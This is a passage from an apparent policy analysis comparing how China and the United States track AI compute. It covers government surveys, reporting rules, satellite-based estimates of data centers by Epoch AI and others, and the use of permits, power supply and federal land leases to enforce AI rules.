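*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a design for the national network, would extend this kind of monitoring. Suppliers would register their compute and receive an identifying code for it. A gateway would then collect live information from the supplier, the platform, the scheduling system and the running application. If the network works as designed, officials could follow a job across provinces, but they would still see only the compute that suppliers offer through the network.

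### Private clusters, smuggled chips and compute abroad

Private clusters probably fall within the surveys but may escape live monitoring. MIIT's registration rule in Shanghai depends on a data center's size and has no stated exception for companies that use their own chips. The narrower interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the "public compute" of China's leading computing companies by 2026, and nearly all public compute by 2028. A cluster that ByteDance or DeepSeek keeps for its own models would not obviously count as public. Such clusters matter most for frontier AI, so the government may have less detailed information about the chips of most interest to an AI regulator than about public compute.

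The notices also went to companies, and nothing in them suggests that they cover military computing.

A survey can count smuggled chips without identifying them as smuggled. Xiamen's format has a field for Nvidia compute but none for how the operator acquired the chips, so an operator reporting honestly would include a smuggled H100 alongside a legal one. But the owner has good reason to leave it out, since a written record could reach the supplier or American investigators. The Shanghai census notice bans companies from leaking survey data, which shows that officials consider it sensitive, but the ban may not reassure owners of smuggled chips.

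The census excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, because each city surveys only the facilities on its own territory. The Institute for Progress estimates this overseas compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly half the official domestic total. Beijing could order companies to report their foreign rentals, but there is no evidence in the surveys or the monitoring rules that it does.

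### Why local figures may be wrong

Local officials collect many of the numbers that Beijing later uses to judge them, so they may have reason to inflate the figures. A national plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), set the 60% utilization target and the 50% threshold for new projects mentioned earlier, both measured by the share of racks filled. A city at 45% that wants another large data center therefore has a reason to overstate how many of its racks are filled.

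Targets for total compute create a similar temptation. Chongqing's 2026 plan aims for the city to be able to schedule 100,000 petaflops of AI compute by 2027, almost as much as the NDA's platform could schedule across all of China at the end of 2025. An official who is falling short could count chips that a company has ordered but not installed, or use a number format that gives a higher total. Prestige is another incentive. Hohhot advertises its first place in a national ranking of green computing, according to Lian, and hopes to become the "compute valley" of the world.

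Subsidies give companies their own reasons to exaggerate. Inner Mongolia refunds 30% of what some customers spend on computing, so a provider and a customer could gain by agreeing to inflate a bill. Where power discounts depend on using Chinese chips, an operator could overstate how many it has. Officials should therefore be most suspicious of figures that bring someone money or permission, though these incentives don't prove fraud.

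Shanghai has tried to discourage false reports. In the 2025 census, each company was primarily responsible for its figures and in principle could not change them after submission. The commission also promised to trace bad data to its source and hold people accountable. These rules put pressure on companies but do little to restrain a local government that wants a higher total.

China has another method that might produce more honest answers. The NDA's survey of data resources, described in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), falls under the Statistics Law, which requires truthful and complete answers and forbids anyone to use information that identifies a respondent for anything except statistics. This rule makes a company with something to hide more likely to answer honestly, but it also prevents an AI regulator from using the answer against the company. The Shanghai notices for the two compute surveys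 do not cite the Statistics Law.

The growth pattern in China's national totals also deserves some caution. AI compute doubled in the second half of 2025 but grew by only 37% in the first half of 2026. It stood at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year. It reached 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026, according to 中評社's *中國智能算力規模達1882EFLOPS*, and 2,185 EFLOPS in June.

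The number of racks also jumped in late 2025, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. At 2.5 kW per rack, the increase equals 7.2 GW in six months.

Companies may have installed that much equipment. But the first provinces were joining MIIT's platform in the same period, so some of the increase could be existing equipment that officials had not counted before. Some could also come from a difference in definitions, because the end-of-year figures are from the NDA and the others are from MIIT. If either is true, China's AI compute grew by less than the official 177% in the year to June 2026.

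### American reporting rules from 2023 to 2025

The United States nearly had a federal register of its largest clusters. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government broad powers to gather information from industry.

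The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, in machines within a single data center and joined by a fast network. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit format, so:

10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 50,500 H100s

The figure is about 101,000 in 16-bit format, and the order didn't specify a format. In either format, the threshold was at least 240 times higher than Shanghai's registration threshold. The US government wanted to know about the few clusters that could train the most powerful models, while the Chinese government wanted an inventory of an industry. Colossus 2 would exceed the American threshold by a factor of about 22. Huawei's Horinger campus would exceed it by about 60% if its buildings counted as one data center and officials used the 8-bit rate.

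The same order also required companies that had trained, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on their security measures and safety tests. The government would have learned where the largest developers' clusters were, how much computing those clusters could do and something about their purpose.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any large training runs or clusters they planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions. The department had already run a pilot survey, so it may still have some responses from 2024.

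A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers.

The Commerce Department had not finished either rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Biden's order the same day, ending the department's instruction to collect reports on computing clusters. The federal reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months, and companies were just starting to build gigawatt campuses.

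### What American authorities can still find out

Much of the information still exists, but it is scattered among agencies that collect it for other reasons. A utility knows where a campus is, how much power its contract allows and how much it uses. Grid operators know the largest planned loads. Texas has gone further by auditing 465 projects, probably the broadest official inquiry into American data centers. But the state designed the audit to sort out a queue for power, and the reported topics do not include chips or their users.

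Federal energy statistics are less detailed. The Energy Information Administration's main annual survey of utilities records electricity sales by broad customer class, such as residential, commercial and industrial. It counts most data centers in the commercial total and does not report them separately. The agency also surveys power plants of 1 MW or more, which helps identify on-site generation at grid-connected campuses.

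Air permits also list the number and size of the generators a site may run. State agencies issue these permits to control pollution, so they don't show which generators a company has installed. They also omit equipment that nobody applied for, such as the turbines at Colossus 2 that drew criticism for lacking permits.

Local tax offices may know more about data center computers than any federal agency does. Virginia counties tax business equipment, and owners file a yearly return listing the cost and purchase year of their computers. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so a return listing $2.6 billion of new equipment implies about 100 MW of IT power. But owners don't have to name the chips on the return, and secrecy rules limit what tax officials can share. In states that exempt servers from tax, officials have less reason to ask about them.

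Stock-market rules sometimes lead companies to disclose more about their data centers. One filing listed about 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, a better count than any regulator had published. Companies disclose such details when investors need them, so a privately held developer may never disclose them.

No single public database brings this information together, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. One attempt to build one is an atlas from the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Because no law requires owners to report the locations of American data centers to the federal government, the laboratory works them out from open sources, much as private researchers do.

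State laws on frontier AI fill little of the gap, because they regulate model developers rather than data center owners. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The largest developers must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires a company to list its clusters or count its chips. They can still help show what compute is used for, since a developer has to acknowledge that it has trained a very large model, wherever the chips are.

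Proposals to track chips have mostly been about exports. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before companies could export them. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill is meant to catch smuggling to China, so it would not create a record of chips that Nvidia sells to a data center in Texas. The technology could work just as well within the United States, but Congress would have to decide that the government should receive the data, and a domestic tracking system would meet stronger objections about privacy and trade secrets.

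### Does planning give Beijing better records?

The Chinese government has more power to demand data than the US government. It can order a survey through three agencies and receive stamped responses from Shanghai's data centers within days. In the United States, one president introduced a reporting requirement and the next abolished it before the permanent rule was ready. China has at least asked every large data center how many chips it has, which the United States has not done.

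However, that advantage has little to do with the national hubs. The census covered any data center in Shanghai, whether or not it was in a designated cluster, and Biden's order would have collected the location and size of every large American computing cluster without restricting where companies could build. A country can let the market decide where data centers go and still keep a register of them. The United States lacks one because of a political choice about reporting.

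State planning helps a government track compute in one respect, because approvals leave records, such as Shanghai's published list of approved projects. An American developer leaves comparable records, but they are spread across a county zoning office, a utility and a state environmental agency. A federal official with enough time could collect them for any one site, though covering every large site in the country would require a research project.

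Planning also makes some of the data worse, because Chinese cities gain or lose projects based on the figures they report. Some American records are distorted too, such as the inflated requests for power in Texas. Records of actual payments are more trustworthy, because a company that overstates its electricity use or the value of its servers gets a larger bill, and metered electricity use is hard to misreport. The best American data are therefore about power, and they may well be more accurate than China's. American data on chips and users are much weaker.

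A government can use power data to check a company's chip count. Suppose a company reports 10,000 H100s. With their share of the servers and networking, they can draw about 12.2 MW. Running at an average of 60 to 80% of that, they would use 64 to 86 million kWh a year before cooling. If the whole site is billed for only 20 million kWh that year, the chips are idle or missing, and an inspector should visit. If it is billed for 300 million kWh, the site probably holds unreported equipment.

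Shanghai is well placed to compare data centers' chip counts with their energy use because the same commission collects the counts and inspects energy use, although its notices don't mention comparing the two. An American regulator could get a data center's electricity use from the utility but would have no official chip count to compare it with.

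## What outsiders can learn from satellites and public records

Researchers outside government can't demand a chip count or an electricity bill, so they estimate what a site holds from the equipment they can see and from documents published for other purposes. Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort of this kind, and its published method lets anyone check where the errors come from.

### From a news report to a compute estimate

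The first step is to find the site. Epoch AI learns of most data centers through news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Searching satellite images of Madison County, the researchers noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta campus in an Ohio business park.

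Outside researchers collect images of a site over time. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters a pixel, sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and the roof added. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images at 30 centimeters a pixel or better. The cooling units, backup generators and substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a building, so it is harder to spot.

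The cooling units give the first estimate of power, since a site can't run more equipment than it can cool. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert this into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
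- Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Identifying the chips is the most indirect step. Sometimes the owner has disclosed their type and number. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building opened in spring 2025 holds Nvidia B200s. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. It multiplies that number by the speed of one chip to get the site's compute.

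Epoch AI has tested the cooling model against sites where it had another source. At one building on Google's Omaha campus, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 MW. This confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's entry for the campus, which also draws on regulatory filings, implies 79 MW of IT power per building, less than half of what an estimate based on the towers alone would give. Either the towers serve more than one building or Google installed far more cooling than its chips need.

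Where Epoch AI could compare the model with less direct evidence, such as a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

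### How an error carries through

Stargate Abilene shows how the steps fit together. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, based on evidence such as company reports and cooling equipment. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. If the buildings hold Nvidia GB200 chips, each chip draws about 1,200 watts and does the work of about 2.53 H100s. Servers and networking multiply the power per chip by 1.74.

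- 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power per building
- 105 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,300 chips
- 50,300 × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents
- 127,000 × 8 buildings ≈ 1.02 million H100-equivalents

This matches Epoch AI's published figure of 1.019 million. The match shows that the steps above reproduce the method, but not that the inputs are right. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

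| Changed input | Compute at Abilene, H100-equivalents | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 million | |
| 139 MW per building | 0.96 million | −5% |
| 190 MW per building | 1.31 million | +29% |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 | 1.19 million | +17% |
| H100 chips | 0.57 million | −44% |

The last row uses the ratio of compute to power at a Microsoft building in San Antonio. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 12,963 H100s and 19 MW of power for that building.

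Even a correct disclosure can be ambiguous. A GB200 package contains two processors, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 processors. Epoch AI finds that sources usually mean the smaller number, but it checks other evidence before deciding.

The choice of chip matters even more in China, where a large site might hold Huawei chips, smuggled Nvidia chips or the slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site has 169 MW of IT power, almost exactly the same as Huawei's site at Horinger. But it puts Zhangbei's computing capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 81,000 at Horinger, because it assumes that Alibaba uses one of the slower Nvidia chips, the H20. If Zhangbei held the same chips as Abilene, it would have about 209,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, if the assumption about the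 chip is right but the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure is between 23,000 and 45,000.

### Ajman and Memphis

A simpler use of imagery is to check whether a company has built what it says it has built. The Federation of American Scientists tried this at two sites. The study isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's work, because its author had helped annotate satellite images for Epoch AI, but its findings rest largely on dated images that others can look up.

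In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site, so the claim was accurate. The company's next update, on April 21, 2025, inaccurately said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that crews had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", though it is hard to see what would have been complete at that stage.

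The schedule also slipped. Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April update it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026. Anyone who relied on the original announcement would have counted 100 MW of working capacity more than a year too early.

The second case was the original Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's later announcement. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW against a published capacity of 300 MW.

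The study's clearest example of enforcement also comes from Memphis. The site's owner, then called xAI, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October shows 12, within the limit of 15 in its new permit. The original photographs were taken from a plane hired for the purpose, though a good satellite image could have shown the same thing. The pictures mattered because the permit was public, which gave residents a limit to compare the count with.

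The study could not identify chips or racks at either site, or determine how hard the fans were running. Ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than operation, because a finished data center changes little from the outside. A neighboring substation may belong to someone else, and clouds can hide a site for weeks. Some of these gaps may narrow. Images taken before the roof goes on sometimes show where the racks will stand, and HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at up to 3.5 meters per pixel. The study suggests using thermal images to look for waste heat from data centers, but it did not test this.

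### Can images reveal the chips?

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study AI compute, questioned how much satellites could do to track it. According to the federation's summary of their argument, it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. The federation replies that images can still verify visible construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

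Nobody has shown a way to identify a chip from orbit. Epoch AI bases its chip estimates on sales data, filings and company statements. Even for Horinger, one of the sites Epoch AI has studied most closely, its highest estimate of compute is about four times its lowest.

Heim and Pilz's point about power has held up less well. Modern AI buildings need so much cooling that most of the equipment has to be outdoors, where researchers can count it. But these counts measure how much power a site could use, and a data center with 100 MW of cooling may be using only 30 MW. Researchers can sometimes tell whether equipment is running. At Zhangbei in December 2025, they saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers and concluded that those were off. Warm air had probably melted the snow on the others. This is evidence that some of the building was working, but it gives little indication of how many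 chips were in use.

Satellite images are better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. If a company says it is running 100,000 GB200s at a site with cooling for only 20 MW, the claim is false. Sufficient cooling wouldn't confirm the claim, because the building could still be half empty. But an apparent lack of cooling doesn't always disprove a claim. A standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own chips.

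### Why American sites are easier to document

Public records fill some of these gaps, and the United States has many more such records than China. In Atlanta, xAI rents part of a building that it shares with other tenants, so satellite images can't show which cooling units serve its chips. But the company's investment, which involved a local financing deal, needed approval from a county development authority. Business Insider reported that documents submitted to the authority listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s.

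Other American entries rely on similarly ordinary documents. Globaia's copy of the data cites securities filings for a CoreWeave site in Georgia and a state licensing agency's construction records for Microsoft's buildings in San Antonio. Epoch AI also uses air permits and has found useful details in a developer's tax agreement in Texas.

Companies can delay this exposure with nondisclosure agreements, as in Tucson, but a large project eventually needs permits. Opponents who go to court, as they did over Virginia's Digital Gateway, put more documents on the public record. Local reporters have good reason to read them because their readers live next to the site. But not every local government puts its permits online.

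Chinese records are thinner but can still reveal a lot. Bloomberg used tender documents and company filings to uncover plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in western China. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* reports 36 data centers, while Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports 39. About 70% of the computing capacity would be at one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The documents identified the type of chip, which satellite images cannot do, but they described only plans and did not show how the developers would get the chips.

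State media also publicize sites that officials are proud of. China Daily names a China Mobile center in the Horinger New Area and gives its peak capacity as 6,700 petaflops, equivalent to about 3,400 to 6,800 H100 chips, depending on the number format. Such publicity helps researchers find a building but is less useful for learning about delays, empty racks or broken rules. In the United States, opponents and local reporters often bring these problems to light.

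Earlier data on China were harder to check. The public version of Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a database of more than 500 systems, leaves the Chinese ones anonymous, so readers can't match them to an address. The newer database of AI data centers names its Chinese sites and shows the evidence for each. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, also includes a map of AI data centers in China.

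### How much of the world's compute is covered

Epoch AI launched the newer database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By the end of March 2026 it covered 26% of the world's AI compute, or 5.2 million of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. In September Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 44% across 86 sites.

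The latest edition covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45% on November 6, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is so wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI works out chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't publish exact numbers.

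China accounts for very little of this coverage. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. The latest edition gives no count by country, but Epoch AI's directory has entries for at least three Chinese sites:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Assumed chips | Latest high-resolution image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
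| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | December 2025 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | August 2026 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | May 2026 |

The three listed Chinese sites together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of China's official total. The share is slightly lower if ChinaTalk's estimate of the national total is right. Epoch AI has also studied Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which may be a fourth entry. If Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, coverage of China would still be below 15%, a third of the worldwide figure.

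The database is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two countries' totals. Its three Chinese sites hold less than 2% of the 13.9 million H100-equivalents that Globaia's copy listed for September 2026, while Pilz and colleagues put China's share of their own dataset at 15%. Much of the difference probably comes from which sites researchers have managed to document. Comparisons between individual sites, such as Horinger and Colossus 2, don't have this problem.

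Estimates based on satellite images and public records go out of date quickly. In the latest edition, Colossus 2 has grown to 1,246 MW and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That growth alone would lower the ratio of Horinger's compute to Colossus 2's from 7% to about 5.5%. An image of Zhangbei from December 2025 could miss a year of changes. The federation says that recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 99 sites would cost about $1.2 million a year, which is trivial for a government but a lot for a newspaper or a small research group.

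### Do hubs make sites easier to find?

In its study, the federation doubts that outsiders can find large data centers from scratch using imagery alone. Hub planning ought to help, because ten designated clusters are much easier to search than a whole country. All three Chinese sites in the table are in or near those clusters. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* likewise maps sites in Zhangjiakou, Horinger and Gui'an (in Guizhou).

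This pattern may partly reflect where researchers looked. The planned sites Bloomberg identified were mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, so a search limited to the hubs would have missed most of them. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centers and that the most advanced are in the biggest and richest cities. A map of the clusters is therefore only a partial guide to Chinese AI.

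When many data centers are built close together, it can also be harder to tell who is using each one. Ulanqab's main development zone has more than thirty data centers, and Epoch AI marks ByteDance's role at the VNET campus there as speculative. A mistake about the owner can lead researchers to assume the wrong chips. If the campus held H20s like those assumed at Zhangbei, its estimated compute would fall from 123,000 H100-equivalents to about 42,000. Researchers also can't always recognize a data center by its appearance. The Taipei Times describes Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, as resembling a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge.

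Developers in the United States cluster around power and fiber on their own, which gives outsiders some of the same help in finding sites that China's official hubs do. Epoch AI covers 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and it found some of the Ohio sites by looking around the same business park. So the greater openness of American records probably helps outsiders more than China's hub map does.

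Small and urban data centers are hard to find in both countries. Epoch AI focuses on the largest data centers and acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some of these sites are inside ordinary city buildings with nothing distinctive on the roof. Shanghai's published approvals, many of them for 18 MW, would give an outsider an address and a power limit, but not the type or number of chips.

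The same number of undetected megawatts can hold more compute in the United States than in China, because American companies have better chips. A site just below 100 MW would hold about 124,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of compute to power, but only about 48,000 at Horinger's. Much smaller sites can also matter if a company has enough of them. The xAI cluster in Atlanta uses about 17 MW and holds around 11,500 H100-equivalents. Satellites would probably miss ten sites like it, which together would have more compute than Horinger.

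## Using site approval and power supply to enforce AI rules

Data center developers depend on land, permits, power and often public money, and a government can attach conditions to each to make them follow its rules. Once a site is running, officials may also be able to inspect it, direct some of its computing to chosen users, or cut off its electricity.

| Lever | China | United States | Speed |
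|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on approval | NDRC, provinces and cities, through project and energy reviews | Cities and counties, under zoning law | Months, and mostly before construction |
| Conditions on public money and power prices | Central and local governments, often through unpublished guidance | States and their utility commissions, through tax law and approved rates | Weeks in China; usually longer in the United States |
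| Conditions on land | Cities that supply the land | Federal agencies and other public landlords, through leases | From the day of signing |
| Inspection | Energy inspectors, under energy-saving rules | Permit agencies, and federal landlords under their leases | Days, where the right exists |
| Allocation of compute | National Data Administration, for sites its platform can schedule | No routine power; the Defense Production Act can put government orders first | Minutes on the Chinese platform |
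| Disconnection | Grid companies, on government orders | Utilities, under contracts, approved rates and state law | Minutes, once someone has the authority |

Officials hold most of their powers over data center sites and electricity for reasons unrelated to AI. Zoning boards consider noise and traffic, and energy inspectors look for wasted electricity. An American county that required a safety test of an AI model before approving a building would probably be challenged in court.

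Cutting off a data center's power is the fastest of these enforcement methods and the crudest, because it also cuts off every other customer at the site. American rules for doing so, such as those in Texas, exist to protect the grid in an emergency. A utility that used them to punish a company for skipping a safety test would risk a lawsuit. Cutting off grid power is also a weaker threat against a campus with its own gas plant.

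China has shut down computing by cutting its power before. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected Bitcoin mines. Researchers at Cambridge later estimated that China still had about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2022. This implies that many miners had gone into hiding, which would be much harder for a gigawatt AI campus.

### China's domestic-chip rules

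China's campaign to replace foreign chips shows how these controls work on AI hardware. It began with pressure on individual companies. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that in August 2025 the industry ministry, MIIT, wanted Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had chosen Nvidia's H20 over Chinese chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September, which raised the companies' electricity costs because Chinese chips are less efficient.

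Several companies complained to regulators. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting the power bills of large data centers by up to 50% if they used domestic chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Sites with foreign chips don't qualify.

The discount is too small to explain much of the switch on its own. At Inner Mongolia's prices, power for a site drawing a steady 100 MW costs about $42 million a year, so the full discount saves $21 million. Servers and networking for 100 MW cost about $2.6 billion at American prices. Five years of the discount would cover about 4% of that, so it is more compensation for obeying the ban than a reason to prefer Chinese chips.

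The funding rule was much tougher. On November 5, The Jakarta Post (2025) carried a Reuters report that new data centers with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had told state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases, and would decide case by case on projects further along. Thubron adds that most Chinese data centers have received some state funding, so the rule could reach far beyond government-owned sites.

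The evidence that developers complied is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who didn't know whether the guidance applied nationally or only in some provinces. They said some projects had stopped before breaking ground, including one in the northwest that had planned to use Nvidia chips. There is no public count of chips developers removed.

Orders to private companies have been even less formal. In January 2026 officials told some of them to buy Nvidia's H200 only when "necessary", but did not define the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). That August Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s, but could use them only in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). By November Beijing was withholding approval to bring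 about 600,000 more into the mainland from Hong Kong, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports.

Chinese buyers have looked for other ways to get chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from China, reportedly sold there for $2.8 million, against about $600,000 elsewhere. The high price suggests that the two countries' restrictions make these racks scarce but still let some through. Demand is strong because buyers want more than 5 million AI chips in 2026, while China expects to have at most 3.5 million domestically designed ones.

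Beijing can therefore impose a hardware rule quickly, and most reliably at the border, where customs officers can hold a shipment. A rule about chip brands is also easy to check, since an inspector can read the label. Enforcing a rule about which models a company trains, or how it tests them, would require usage records that Beijing mostly lacks.

### Security conditions on American federal land

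The United States came close to using land to enforce AI safety rules. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The order, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the departments to include several conditions in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed:

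- security standards to protect the site and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models that companies developed, ran or stored there
- reports on investors, with a federal right to limit the involvement of risky ones
- a plan to offer spare computing to startups and small firms on fair terms
- enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour

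Applicants might also have had to describe the training they planned. The leases would thus have given the government information about a site's purpose and some influence over who used it.

The conditions applied only to companies that wanted federal land, so a developer could avoid them by building on a private site. They would have worked only if federal land and faster permits were worth more to companies than the conditions cost. The safety evaluations might have been cheap enough, but the clean-power requirement could have cost far more and might have driven away companies that would have accepted the rest.

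President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), has no terms on model evaluations or weight security. The departments were supposed to name winning companies by June 30, but in July the Department of Energy was still choosing which of its sites to offer, so it probably signed no leases on Biden's terms.

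Later federal offers have kept to the conditions a landlord usually sets. In January 2026 the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) offered 50-year leases at four installations. The main terms were not negotiable, so the Army could have added safety conditions. But its stated aim was to earn as much as possible from the land, and strict conditions would lower what companies were willing to pay.

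The Army then chose the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* says neither deal was final. NNSA (2026), the agency that oversees the Energy Department's Savannah River site, says any lease there will also depend on safety and security evaluations, but it doesn't mention evaluating AI models.

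By November 2026 the Army's main interest was electricity. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army offered land at nine bases on 25-year leases and ruled out proposals for a data center without a power plant. The developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Army's first preference is for data center buildings secure enough for classified work, which serves its own needs as a possible customer.

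A federal lease still gives the government more control than it has over a private site. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) says that these leases include inspection rights, which are usually more limited in private leases. A company that gives the government false information may also face penalties for fraud.

The law authorizing the Army leases lets the military cancel them at will unless it waives that right, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). Banks would be reluctant to finance a multibillion-dollar campus that the military could close at any time, so developers will probably ask for the waiver. Lenders might more readily accept a right to cancel only after a serious security violation.

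### Laws that follow the developer

Some laws, such as the frontier AI laws in California and New York, regulate the developer rather than the data center. A company can't escape California's safety-reporting rules by moving a training run from California to Texas. China has also regulated developers directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public in China.

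This approach suits most safety rules better, because the danger usually comes from the model, which a company can copy to another site. It also means that counties and power companies don't have to judge AI systems. But it depends on fines, lawsuits and honest reporting, while a site lease can let officials enter the building. State AI laws also face opposition from Washington. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge some of them in court.

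A legislature could combine the two approaches by placing the safety duty on the developer and letting inspectors check compliance wherever the model trains. The site's power contract or lease would guarantee the inspectors access.

### Does state direction make safety rules easier to enforce?

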